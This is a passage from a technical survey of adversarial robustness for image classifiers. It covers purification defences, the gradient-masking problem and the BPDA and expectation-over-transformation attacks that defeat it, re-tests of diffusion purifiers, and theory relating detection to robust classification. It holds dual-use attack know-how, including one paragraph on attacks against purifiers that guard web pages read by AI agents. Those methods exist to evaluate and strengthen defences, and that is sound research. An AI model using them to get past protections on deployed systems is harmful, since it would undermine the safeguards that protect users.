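The method in *PixelDefend* (2017) sets such a limit. It uses PixelCNN, a generative model that goes through an image one colour value at a time and gives a probability to each of the 256 possible values, based on the values before it. Suppose a value is 120 and PixelDefend may change it by up to 8. It picks the most probable value from 112 to 128, say 115, even if 90 has a higher probability. It then moves to the next value, taking the 115 into account. Because it never revises a choice, it only approximates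 the most probable image within the limit. As *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out, the idea is close to MagNet's, with one model serving as both detector and reformer.

The designers of PixelDefend reported 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for an ordinary classifier, at a budget of about 8 on the 0–255 scale.

Defense-GAN replaces each input with an image made by the generator from a generative adversarial network. The generator turns a short list of numbers z into an image G(z). Defense-GAN searches for the z whose image is closest to the input, then classifies G(z) instead of the input. If the generator can produce only natural-looking images, G(z) should not contain the adversarial perturbation.

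### Adding noise and removing it

Diffusion models, which also power many image generators, learn to remove noise from images in small steps. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) used one as a cleaner in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, and called the method DiffPure. It first adds random noise to the input:

x(t) = √α · x + √(1 − α) · noise

The number α falls from 1 towards 0 as the designer adds more noise. The diffusion model then removes the noise, and an ordinary classifier labels the result.

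In its CIFAR-10 setting, DiffPure uses an α of about 0.90. With pixels scaled from −1 to 1, it multiplies each value by 0.95 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.32. An attacker's budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale is 0.063 on the −1 to 1 scale, about a fifth of the noise's standard deviation.

Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and adversarial images closer together. Noise also erases the image's content, so the best amount is fairly small.

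DiffPure's reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 89.02% on clean images and 70.64% under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255. The best adversarially trained network of the same size, without extra data, had reached 65.24% under the same attack. DiffPure also seemed to handle several kinds of attack. In a separate test, it scored 70.0% against ℓ∞ changes, 70.9% against ℓ2 changes and 55.0% against small spatial distortions. A network adversarially trained on ℓ∞ changes scored 49.0%, 19.2% and 4.8% on the same three.

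The price was speed. The cleaning time grows with the amount of noise, and Nie and colleagues considered the method unsuitable for real-time tasks.

### Why a blocked gradient looks like robustness

Cleaning can cause gradient masking, because it adds a computation before the classifier that may have no useful gradient for the attacker. An attack can then fail even though adversarial examples exist, and the failure raises the measured robust accuracy just as real robustness would.

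Athalye and colleagues use the term *obfuscated gradients* for gradient masking that follows from the design of the defence. They distinguish three kinds, and cleaners supplied an example of each:

| Kind | Cause | Cleaner | Accuracy in the designers' tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shattered | A step without a usable gradient, such as rounding | Image processing (Guo and colleagues) | Over 60% | 0% |
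| Stochastic | Random choices at run time | Random resizing and padding (Xie and colleagues) | 32.8% | 0% |
| Vanishing or exploding | A long chain of computations | PixelDefend | 46% | 9% |

To get around shattered gradients, Athalye and colleagues run the cleaner as usual to get the classifier's answer, but compute the gradient as if the cleaner had returned its input unchanged. They call this backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The approximation is good because a cleaner usually returns something close to its input. The same method defeats the rounding in the earlier 100-input example.

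Against random defences, the attacker averages the gradient over many runs, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to one pixel is +3 in one run, −1 in a second and +1 in a third. An attacker who sees only the second run lowers the pixel. The mean gradient is +1, so raising the pixel increases the loss on average.

When a cleaner uses a long chain of computation, an attacker can sometimes bypass it by searching only among images that the cleaner would return unchanged. Athalye and colleagues used this approach against Defense-GAN and found images close to a handwritten digit that the generator could produce and the classifier got wrong. Even an ideal Defense-GAN would pass these images straight to the classifier. The real system searches imperfectly and often returns a slightly different image, which happened to block the attack.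 A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded 45% of the time against the real system.

Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences, seven of which relied on obfuscated gradients. Four of those seven cleaned inputs before classification. The attacks completely broke every one of the seven except Defense-GAN, which they broke partially. The other two defences used adversarial training, and the attacks could not reduce their robustness below what their designers had claimed. Putting PixelDefend in front of an adversarially trained network did not make the network more robust.

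They also list warning signs that an attack is failing for the wrong reason:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

Designers soon began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that their defences did not obfuscate gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object to this in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* because the five signs do not cover every case, as Athalye and colleagues had said when they proposed them.

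### Testing DiffPure again

DiffPure is hard to test because it is random and runs a large network about a hundred times in a row. Computing a gradient the usual way requires storing the intermediate results of every run, which takes more memory than a graphics processor has.

Nie and colleagues needed the gradient of the whole system, so they computed it with the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving a second equation instead of storing the intermediate steps. This gradient is exact in theory, but in practice it depends on the accuracy of a numerical solver.

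Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, replaced the adjoint method with a shorter "surrogate" process that removes the same total noise in fewer, larger steps, so that ordinary methods can compute its gradient. DiffPure's robust accuracy fell from 74.38% with the adjoint method to 46.84%. For GDMP, another diffusion purifier, it fell from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06%. They also found that AutoAttack, the standard test for hardened networks, was too weak here. DiffPure's robust accuracy was 63.60% under AutoAttack, compared with 46.84% under projected gradient descent with averaging over random runs.

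Later tests used gradient checkpointing, which stores only the image after each denoising step and recomputes everything else when needed. This gives the exact gradient but roughly doubles the computing time. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) used it in *ADBM* to run 200 attack steps with 20 random runs at each step. Doubling either number did not make the attack stronger. Du, Hill and Cai (May 2026) published a similar test in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* and judged each altered image by its average result over 50 cleanings.

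| Test of DiffPure on CIFAR-10, budget of 8 | How the attacker got the gradient | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | BPDA | 81.40% |
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint method | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | Surrogate process | 46.84% |
| Li and colleagues | Exact | 45.83% |
| Du and colleagues | Exact | 42.75% |

The tests used samples of about 500 images, so differences of one or two percentage points could be chance, but DiffPure's fall from about 70% to about 45% is far too large for that. The fall takes it from the level of the best hardened networks of 2022 to roughly that of Mądry and colleagues' network, which scores 44.04% on RobustBench.

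On ImageNet, at a budget of 4, Du and colleagues measured 22% robust accuracy, where Nie and colleagues had reported 40.93% for the same classifier. They also tested a purifier built on an energy-based model, an older kind of generative model. Its robust accuracy was 49.80% under BPDA and 6.08% under an attack using exact gradients.

The first row of the table, for BPDA, is the most misleading, even though BPDA was the attack that broke PixelDefend. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), blurring and JPEG compression return an image close to the input, so an attacker loses little by treating them as if they did nothing. Diffusion purifiers substantially change even clean images, so the same approximation works poorly against them.

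Even an adaptive attack made in good faith can therefore overstate a defence's robustness. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes one attack on a diffusion purifier that used a separate type of network, a U-Net, to supply gradients, and accuracy stayed at 69%. A second attack computed the gradient through the entire defence and reduced accuracy to 28.1% on average. It kept two high-end graphics processors busy for two days, which may explain why designers use weaker attacks. However, Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence gains no robustness merely by slowing the attacker down.

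### Counting success against a random defence

When cleaning is random, the system may classify the same altered image correctly in one run and wrongly in the next, so testers have to decide what counts as a successful attack. Suppose the system misclassifies an altered image in 20% of runs. A test with a single run will probably record the image as safe. Du and colleagues' test will too, because the average of 50 runs favours the correct label. But an attacker who can submit the image ten times has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of succeeding at least once.

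Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *DiffHammer* that single-run tests understate this risk. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) agree in *DiffBreak*, noting that senders of spam and phishing messages can usually retry as often as they like. They also found errors in earlier code for exact gradients. One was a rounding error that made the backward calculation call the diffusion model at slightly different time steps from the forward calculation. After they corrected the gradients and counted repeated attempts, robust accuracy fell below 17.19%.

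The choice of rule can also make an attack look too strong. *DiffAttack* (2023), an earlier attack designed for diffusion purifiers, reported a robust accuracy of 46.88% for DiffPure. When Du and colleagues ran its pipeline and averaged over 50 cleanings, they got 61.57%. Which rule fits better depends on the system. A service that locks an account after one failure is closer to the single run, while a public upload form is closer to the rule that Kassis and colleagues use.

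A defender can reduce the risk from repeated attempts by cleaning several copies of each input and taking a majority vote, which takes several times the computation. Kassis and colleagues found this partly effective against attacks with the usual perturbation limits. They then designed an attack that makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels, which reduced robust accuracy to about 0% even with voting. Because that attack limits the change in a measure of visual similarity rather than the change to each pixel, its result is not directly comparable with the others.

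### How much of the protection is cleaning

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, found that diffusion purifiers lost most of their robustness when the attacker knew the random numbers as well as the model. They conclude that the randomness mainly hides the best direction of attack, and that the cleaning itself can be weak.

In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) found that their purifier kept 71.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker used one random run at each step, 59.3% when the attacker averaged over runs, and 23.7% when the attacker knew the random numbers.

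By the standard that Carlini and colleagues set, a defence may keep secret the random numbers it draws afresh for each input, so 23.7% is not a fair estimate of its robustness in normal use. It estimates the protection that remains without this randomness. An ordinary network would score about 0%, so the cleaning does help.

The purifier squeezes altered versions of an image together but does not restore the original, contrary to what Nie and colleagues had suggested. Liu and Wei found that the average ℓ2 distance from the clean image rose from 1.08 before cleaning to 3.64 after it. With the random numbers fixed, altered versions of an image that started about 1.00 from their common centre ended up 0.24 from it. The attacker's change therefore shrinks to about a quarter of its size, but around a new image. Purifiers that squeezed harder were more robust.

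### The defenders' replies

Most designers of newer purifiers accept the criticism of the early tests. *NADD* (2026), for example, concedes that the adjoint method can overstate robustness, and uses the surrogate process instead. The designers disagree about how to improve the cleaning.

One approach is to train the purifier on attacks. Li and colleagues train a diffusion model to turn noisy adversarial images directly into clean ones. Under their own stronger test, this gained an average of 4.4 points over DiffPure on CIFAR-10. Liu and colleagues also add adversarial perturbations when training the diffusion model, and report consistent gains. Both methods leave the classifier unchanged, but they lose part of cleaning's original advantage, that the designer did not need to choose an attack in advance. However, Li and colleagues report that their purifier handles unfamiliar attacks much better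 than adversarial training does.

Another approach is to make purification deterministic. *PurSAMERE* (2026) describes such a purifier, which reaches 69.08% robust accuracy even when the attacker knows the random seed. That is nearly three times the 23.7% that Liu and Wei measured for ordinary diffusion purification, but the PurSAMERE test used BPDA, which can overstate robustness. DiffPure scored 81.40% under BPDA and about 45% under exact gradients.

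*TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) reported the highest figures. Its purifier adjusts the image repeatedly using the diffusion model's predictions at several noise levels, with high noise giving a reliable outline and low noise restoring detail. Robust accuracy was about 88% when the attacker used a one-step approximation of the gradient. When the attack took the whole purification process into account, the basic version scored 71.09%. A version with an added model of adversarial perturbations, which the designer has to train on examples of attacks, scored 87.50%.

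The second test is much better, but it covered only 128 images, so the lower figure has a margin of error of about eight points. It also used AutoAttack, which Lee and Kim had found weaker than projected gradient descent against randomised purifiers. Still, the version with the added model scored 90.10% on 64 images against the smooth attack from *DiffBreak*, while a standard diffusion purifier scored 0.0%.

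Testing purifiers remains difficult even for people who know this history. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (November 2026) tested diffusion purifiers on web pages that AI agents have to read, using an attack that computed exact gradients through every denoising step. Running the attack for longer on 20 pages lowered one purifier's accuracy by another 2.5 points and a second's by 15. The paper also tested 10 pages with a budget of 128 on the 0–255 scale, which is enough to turn any page a uniform grey. Accuracy should then have dropped to the level of guessing, but it was still 30% and 35% for the two purifiers. Unless an agent can guess that well, the attack missed changes that would have worked, and the purifiers' measured accuracy at smaller budgets is probably too high as well.

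## Whether detection is easier than correct classification

A detector only has to flag an input as suspect, whereas a purifier has to produce an image that the classifier will label correctly, and a hardened network has to correctly label the adversarial input itself. Many researchers have therefore assumed that detection is easier, even after Carlini and Wagner showed in 2017 how badly early detectors did against informed attackers.

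Detection is closer in difficulty to classification than it looks. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) proved that any detector that withstands every change up to a distance ε can be converted into a classifier that withstands every change up to ε/2, although the classifier may be too slow to run in practice.

He illustrates the point with two hypothetical defences for CIFAR-10. The first is a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at a budget of 4/255. The second can also reject inputs, and has 90% robust accuracy at 8/255. The two claims are equivalent apart from computing time, but the second was harder to judge. Most researchers would have doubted the first because the best known result at 4/255 without extra training data was then about 79%, whereas detectors had no comparable record.

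### Turning a detector into a classifier

In the proof, a detector is robust on an original input x if it accepts x and labels it correctly, and if it either rejects or correctly labels each altered version within ε of x. Requiring it to accept x rules out a detector that rejects everything. A detector's robust accuracy with detection is the share of original inputs on which it is robust.

Tramèr's classifier handles a received input x̂ as follows:

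1. Run the detector on x̂. If the detector accepts it, output the detector's label.
2. If the detector rejects x̂, search the inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and output that input's label.
3. If there is no such input, guess.

Suppose the detector is robust on x, and an attacker moves x by at most ε/2 to produce x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, the label it assigns is correct, because x̂ lies within ε of x.

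If the detector rejects x̂, the search will find an accepted point, because the detector accepts x, which lies within ε/2 of x̂. The search may stop at a different accepted point x′, but x′ is within ε/2 of x̂ and therefore within ε of x. A detector that is robust on x does not accept a point that close with a wrong label, so the label of x′ is correct.

Tramèr compares this with error-correcting codes. If a sender repeats each binary digit three times, the only valid messages are 000 and 111. A receiver can detect up to two flipped digits but correct only one, by choosing the nearest valid message.

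The classifier with 100 inputs shows where the factor of two comes from. Rejecting scores within 0.2 of zero raised the shift that an attacker needs from 0.05 to 0.07. A wider rejection band requires a larger shift, but a band that extends 0.5 either side of zero also rejects the original input, whose score is 0.5. Just below that width, the attacker needs a shift of almost 0.1, so rejection can at most double the shift needed for this input.

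The constructed classifier copies every label that the detector gives to a clean input, so it makes no more errors on clean inputs than the detector does, if false alarms count as errors. It may make fewer, because it looks for a label when the detector rejects an input. Its robust accuracy at ε/2 is at least the detector's robust accuracy with detection at ε.

Tramèr also proved the converse. Given a classifier that is robust at ε/2, a detector can reject any input that has a differently labelled point within ε/2. Suppose this detector accepts an altered input x̂, within ε of the original input x, that the classifier labels wrongly. Then the classifier gives the same wrong label to every point within ε/2 of x̂, including the midpoint between x̂ and x. That midpoint is also within ε/2 of x, so the classifier is not robust on x.

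The drawback is greater in this direction, because the detector rejects clean inputs that lie close to a boundary, so its clean accuracy falls to the classifier's robust accuracy. For the CIFAR-10 record network, clean accuracy would fall from 93.68% to 73.71%, assuming the network's AutoAttack score is exact.

### What the proof requires and what it leaves open

The proof works for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, such as ℓ∞, ℓ2 or ℓ0, where the direct distance between two points is never greater than the distance through a third. It does not cover adversarial patch attacks, which alter one connected block of pixels. If one small patch in the top corner of an image changes x into x̂, and another in the bottom corner changes x̂ into x′, no single small patch can change x into x′.

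The theorem also requires the detector to withstand every change to the input within ε. It gives no guarantee if the detector has only caught the attacks its designers ran.

The main limitation is the size of the search. For a CIFAR-10 detector with a budget of 8/255, the search covers every image within 4/255 of the received one. Each of the 3,072 pixel values can take up to nine settings, which allows about 10²⁹³¹ images. A gradient method might find an image that the detector accepts, but it is not guaranteed to. An efficient detector may therefore exist for a task that has no efficient robust classifier.

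Researchers have constructed artificial tasks for which robust classifiers exist but, under cryptographic assumptions, are computationally hard to learn. Tramèr notes that his theorem does not extend this hardness to detectors, so detection could be computationally easier than correct classification on such tasks. The theorem does extend limits that hold regardless of computing power. On some tasks, for instance, any classifier must give up clean accuracy to gain robust accuracy, and detectors face a similar trade-off at twice the distance.

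Tramèr doubts that the loophole matters much for image recognition. Adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, so the limit seems to be data rather than computation, and his construction needs no more data than the detector did. This argument has weakened somewhat since 2022, because the best hardened networks now train on hundreds of millions of generated images, which means computation can substitute for data.

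In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) assumed that both attacker and defender have limited computing resources. They proved that defending by detection and defending by answering correctly are equivalent for classification. For generative tasks, where one input can have many valid answers, they constructed an example in which, under cryptographic assumptions, a defender can answer well but provably cannot detect the attack.

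Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) explain in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, a revised version of this work, why their proof for classification does not extend to generation. If two classifiers give the same input different labels, at least one is wrong, whereas two different answers to a generative task may both be valid.

In their setting, which differs from Tramèr's, an attacker may send any inputs, and the defender succeeds if a rule flags the attacker's batch at a noticeably different rate from an ordinary batch. Under the revised theorem, every learnable classification task has either a defence or an attack that fools every defender, provided that the winning side has roughly the square of its opponents' resources. At one setting of the constants, the defence guarantees only that either the attacker causes errors on at most 25% of inputs or the flagging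 rates differ by 0.005 percentage points. The result therefore has little bearing on detectors that people might deploy.

### Fourteen published detectors

Tramèr used his theorem to check the claims of 14 published detectors. Most of their designers had not reported robust accuracy with detection, so he calculated a lower bound from three figures that they had reported:

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 100% − (false alarms + missed attacks + ordinary classification errors)

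The bound is cautious, because an input that the classifier gets wrong and the detector also flags counts twice.

A detector that Raghuram and colleagues published in 2021 illustrates the check. On CIFAR-10, its classifier had an error rate of 5%. The detector missed at most 19% of attacks at an ℓ2 distance of up to 4, while flagging at most 20% of clean images. By the theorem, these figures imply a classifier with a robust accuracy of at least 100 − (20 + 19 + 5) = 56% at a distance of 2. The best classifier that Tramèr knew of had 10%.

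Raghuram and colleagues had used attacks designed for their detector, so the result was not obviously due to careless testing. Their figures for MNIST were even less plausible. They allowed changes of up to 8.9 in ℓ2, which is much more than the average distance from an MNIST digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed changes that large can usually submit a genuine image of another digit, which a useful detector has to accept.

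The table lists this result and six others. Among the six, Miller and colleagues' claim on CIFAR-10 exceeded the record by 45 points, while Roth and colleagues' claim did not exceed it.

| Detector | Data and distance ε | Claimed robust accuracy with detection at ε | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.5 | At least 98% | 94% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 2.7 | At least 43% | 36% |
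| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 2.9 | At least 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 4.0 | At least 56% | 10% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | At least 66% | 79% |
| Feature squeezing (Xu and colleagues) | ImageNet, ℓ2 1.0 | At least 67% | 54% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet, ℓ∞ 10/255 | At least 76% | 30% |

Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier more robust than the best one known, though none of the designers had claimed a breakthrough in classification. Tramèr describes the implied robustness as far beyond the state of the art. The margin was under ten points for three of the twelve and between 11 and 74 points for the other nine.

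Most of these detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, not attacks aimed at the detector, and stronger attacks later broke many of them completely. Of the detectors in the table, feature squeezing and those by Grosse, Feinman, Hendrycks and their colleagues had all failed before Tramèr's check.

Passing the check is not evidence that a detector works. Roth and colleagues' noise-based detector was one of only two that passed, and *Are Odds Really Odd?* had already bypassed it.

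### Detectors published in 2025 and 2026

*A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) does not cite the reduction. Its detector uses small networks to reconstruct the activity in a classifier's inner layers from its final layer, and treats an image as suspicious when the reconstruction errors are large and concentrated in a few layers. It also measures how much the classifier's output changes when the image is slightly transformed.

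On CIFAR-10, with a threshold that flagged 5% of clean images, the system accepted and correctly labelled 88.70% of clean images. Projected gradient descent at 8/255 caused it to accept and mislabel only 0.73% of images. By Tramèr's bound, these results imply a classifier with about 88% robust accuracy (88.70 − 0.73) at 4/255. The underlying network had only ordinary training, and without the detector the same attack reduced its accuracy to zero. The best hardened network in Tramèr's comparison, trained without extra data, reached 79%.

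Yun and colleagues also ran an attack that targeted the classifier and the detector together. The system withstood this attack on only 20.7% to 23.4% of the images that the classifier had originally labelled correctly. The check would have cast doubt on the first result without anyone designing the second attack.

Yun and colleagues got their best result against the combined attack by pairing the detector with an adversarially trained classifier. This system withstood the attack on 93.3% to 93.6% of the images that the classifier had labelled correctly before the attack. If the classifier's clean accuracy were 90%, the attack would succeed on about 6 images in 100 and false alarms would reject up to 5 more, leaving 79%. That matches the older record at half the distance, so the claim is ambitious but not absurd. They acknowledge that stronger attacks on the detector remain to be tried.

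In *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) cite the reduction as part of their motivation, but consider its construction to require too much computation to deploy. They build a certified detector from a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a network's output can change as its input changes.

The classifier with 100 inputs has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in ℓ2, so an input change of size at most 0.4 moves its score by at most 0.4. If such a change turns a positive score negative, the new score must lie between −0.4 and 0. A detector that rejects every score within 0.4 of zero therefore catches every successful attack of that size, however the attacker found it. It also rejects every clean input whose score is in that range.

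For ordinary deep networks, no one knows a useful value of the constant, so Zhang and colleagues estimate it near each input. In tests on one CIFAR-10 network, their detectors caught every successful attack, and 62% to 82% of these detections came with a proof.

At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, one of the detectors falsely flagged 93.6% of clean images, which limited its robust accuracy with detection to at most 6.4%. After the classifier was adversarially trained, the detector falsely flagged 32.2% of clean images and still caught at least 99% of attacks. The detector became more useful because the classifier had become more robust, which fits Tramèr's view that detection and robust classification advance together.

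Two papers are too few to show how common the check is. But if a paper leaves the work behind the check out of its references, or cites it only as motivation, readers still don't know how the paper's results compare with those of the best classifier at half the distance.

### Guarantees for classifiers that may abstain

The strongest theoretical case for rejection comes from *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser et al., 2020), which considers an attacker with unlimited computing power who can send any inputs, not just slightly altered ones. A classifier that must always answer cannot keep its error rate low against this attacker, who can find one mistake and keep repeating it. *Beyond Perturbations* proves that a classifier that may abstain can keep its error rate low, provided that it sees a whole batch of unlabelled inputs before deciding which to reject.

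Rejectron first trains a classifier h on labelled examples. It then looks for another classifier of the same type that agrees with h on all the training examples but disagrees with it on many inputs in the batch. If it finds one, it rejects every input on which the two disagree and searches again. It stops when no remaining classifier disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the batch.

Suppose the inputs are single numbers, and the correct label is positive above some unknown threshold. The highest negative training example is 3 and the lowest positive one is 5, so h puts the threshold at 4. The true threshold is 4.6. An attacker who discovers this sends 4.3 a thousand times, and h wrongly labels it positive. But a classifier with its threshold at 4.8 fits the training examples equally well and labels all thousand inputs negative, so Rejectron rejects everything between 4 and 4.8.

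The error guarantee holds because the true rule is one of the candidates. It agrees with h on the training examples, so if h were wrong about more than a fraction ε of the accepted inputs, the search would not have stopped. The algorithm also never rejects a training example, so it should rarely reject new inputs from the same source.

With n training examples and a batch of n inputs, the error rate on the batch and the rejection rate on genuine inputs are both at most

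ε* = √((2d/n) · log₂ 2n) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ)

Here δ is the probability that the guarantee fails, and d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that a type of classifier can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers with 100 inputs, d is 100. With 50,000 training examples and a δ of 1%, the bound is 26%, and with a million examples it is 6.5%.

The guarantee has demanding conditions:

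- The VC dimension must be small compared with n. For deep networks it is typically at least as large as the number of parameters, so the bound exceeds 100% and is worthless.
- Some classifier of the chosen type must be perfect. If the best one is wrong on a share η of inputs, nobody can guarantee a combined rate of errors and rejections below roughly √η, which is 10% when η is 1%.
- The correct labelling rule must not change between training and use.
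- The system must be able to wait for a batch, or to review its decisions afterwards.
- An efficient method must exist for finding the classifier with the fewest errors on any labelled set, which is itself a hard problem for many types of classifier.

The rejection guarantee covers only genuine inputs. An attacker who replaces most of the batch may cause the system to reject most of it, which may be the right response.

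This does not contradict Tramèr's result. His construction converts a detector that applies one fixed rule to every input. Rejectron sets its rule after receiving the attacker's batch, so a different attack would produce a different rule, and the construction does not apply.

Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified variant on handwritten letters. It kept accuracy high, and the inputs it rejected were mostly repeated errors and, in a second test, capital letters, which had not appeared in training. They did not test optimised perturbations of images. The theory therefore supports rejection when inputs arrive in batches and the classifier is simple, but gives little support to detectors that judge one image at a time for a deep network.

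### Evidence that would settle the question

An efficient way of turning detectors into classifiers would show that detection is no easier in practice, though Tramèr thinks this is implausible, at least with his method. Showing that detection is easier would require finding a natural task with an efficient detector and proving that no efficient classifier for that task is equally robust at half the distance. The known hardness results concern artificial tasks.

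Certified defences allow a cleaner comparison than most, because no later attack can overturn a correct certificate. In Tramèr's comparison on CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier kept 39% accuracy at a distance of 4/255, and a certified detector kept 37% at 8/255. When the distances were doubled, the classifier kept 33% at 8/255 and the detector 32% at 16/255. The theorem predicts this near match if current methods are no better at one task than the other.

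A certified detector that clearly beat the best certified classifier at half the distance, with the same training data and at a practical speed, would be evidence that detection is easier than correct classification. It would not be conclusive, because certifying a classifier may be harder than making it robust.

The test for detectors without certificates is to compare their robust accuracy with detection at ε to the robust accuracy at ε/2 of the best classifier trained on the same data. If a detector scored much higher, and still did after outsiders with access to its code had attacked the whole system, that would show that detection is easier than correct classification. Detectors would need a public benchmark that records the best known attack on each one, as RobustBench does for classifiers.

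## Preparing for attacks in advance or learning from them

Biggio and Roli illustrate reactive defence with the history of spam. Early filters judged an email by its text, and spammers got past them by misspelling the words that gave them away. In 2005 spammers started putting the whole message in an attached picture, which text filters could not read, and by 2006 and 2007 they were sending large amounts of image spam. Filter designers responded by storing fingerprints of known spam pictures and using character recognition to read the text in suspicious ones. Spammers then covered the pictures with random noise, which made them look similar to the distorted letters that websites use to keep out spam programs. Designers next trained classifiers on low-level visual features of the pictures. Image spam has since declined, but spammers still invent new tricks.

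At every step, the designers acted after the attack. Reacting this way cannot stop an attack that nobody has seen before, so Biggio and Roli want designers to simulate attacks before release. But a designer who simulated attacks in 2004 would probably have tried misspellings and extra words, and the improved filter would still have been unable to read text in an image. Simulation protects against unforeseen attacks only if robustness to the simulated attacks carries over to them.

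### Robust to one kind of change, open to another

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained a CIFAR-10 network on ℓ∞ changes, which altered each pixel value by up to 4 on the 0–255 scale. The network classified 71.0% of test images correctly under that attack. Accuracy fell to 16.4% when the attacker could choose, for each image, between an ℓ∞ change and one limited in ℓ1, the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values. It was 8.7% when the alternative to the ℓ∞ change was to rotate the image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to three pixels. A network trained only on rotations and shifts scored 0.0% against ℓ∞ changes.

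Some robustness did carry over. A network trained on ℓ1 changes still scored 53.4% against ℓ∞ changes, although the reverse transfer was poor.

The earlier classifier, with 100 weak inputs (0.05 or −0.05) and one strong one (1 or −1, with the wrong sign 10% of the time), shows how such gaps arise. An ℓ∞ attacker can change every input slightly, while an ℓ1 attacker can use the whole budget on one input.

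| Weights | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 | Robust accuracy, ℓ1 budget of 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 on each weak input | 0% | 100% |
| 1 on the strong input | 90% | 0% |
| 0.1 on each weak input, 0.2 on the strong one | 90% | 100% |

A designer who prepared only for ℓ∞ changes might choose the classifier in the second row, which an ℓ1 attacker could then fool every time by moving the strong input from 1 to just below 0. The classifier in the third row resists both attacks, but no classifier can resist both at larger budgets. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 can move all the weak inputs of a positive example from 0.05 to −0.05. An attacker with an ℓ1 budget of 2 can move the strong input of a negative example from −1 to 1. Both attacks produce the same input, so one of them succeeds whichever label the classifier gives it.

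Tramèr and Boneh prove a general version of this, in which the weak inputs also vary at random. At the corresponding budgets, no classifier can have an average error below 50% across the two attacks, which is the error of a classifier that gives every input the same label. They prove a similar but looser limit for ℓ∞ changes and rotations. Real images are far more complicated than this task, and Tramèr and Boneh do not claim that the conflict is unavoidable in practice.

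The obvious remedy is to train on every kind of change the designer can think of. For each training image, Tramèr and Boneh generated one adversarial example of each kind and trained on the one that raised the loss most. On CIFAR-10, the resulting network classified 61.1% of images correctly when the attacker could choose between ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes, compared with the 66.2% that would have been possible if the two kinds had not interfered with each other. The computation needed for training also grows in proportion to the number of kinds.

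On MNIST, a network trained on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes together reached only about 50% accuracy under attack. It had learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold. This defends well against ℓ∞ changes, because most pixels in a picture of a digit are zero and a limited change cannot lift them over the threshold, but an ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker can lift a few pixels over it. The gradient is zero below the threshold, so the gradient attacks used in training never found those changes. Attacks that use only the network's outputs exposed the weakness that this gradient masking had hidden.

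Attackers can also combine types of change that a network was trained on separately. Tramèr and Boneh trained another CIFAR-10 network on ℓ∞ changes and on rotations with shifts, and it scored 65.7% when the attacker could use either type but not both. They then blended the two, using a fraction of the allowed size of each, with the fractions adding up to one. Accuracy fell to 56.0%, and in a similar test on MNIST it fell from 83.8% to 62.6%.

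### Snow, fog and other surprises

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, designed attacks intended to differ from those a defence was prepared for. One covers a photograph with artificial snowflakes whose brightness and direction the attacker chooses, and another adds fog. They trained 48 networks on 100 classes of ImageNet and scored each one on each attack, with 100 meaning that it did as well as the best network trained on that attack.

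| Training | Clean accuracy | Score against ℓ∞ changes | Average score against six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, budget of 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, budget of 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, budget of 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, best of six budgets | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Training on ℓ∞ changes tripled the network's score against attacks it had not been trained on. Raising the training budget beyond about 8, however, made the network worse against every other kind of attack. A developer who tested only with ℓ∞ attacks would have chosen the network trained with a budget of 16 and missed this loss.

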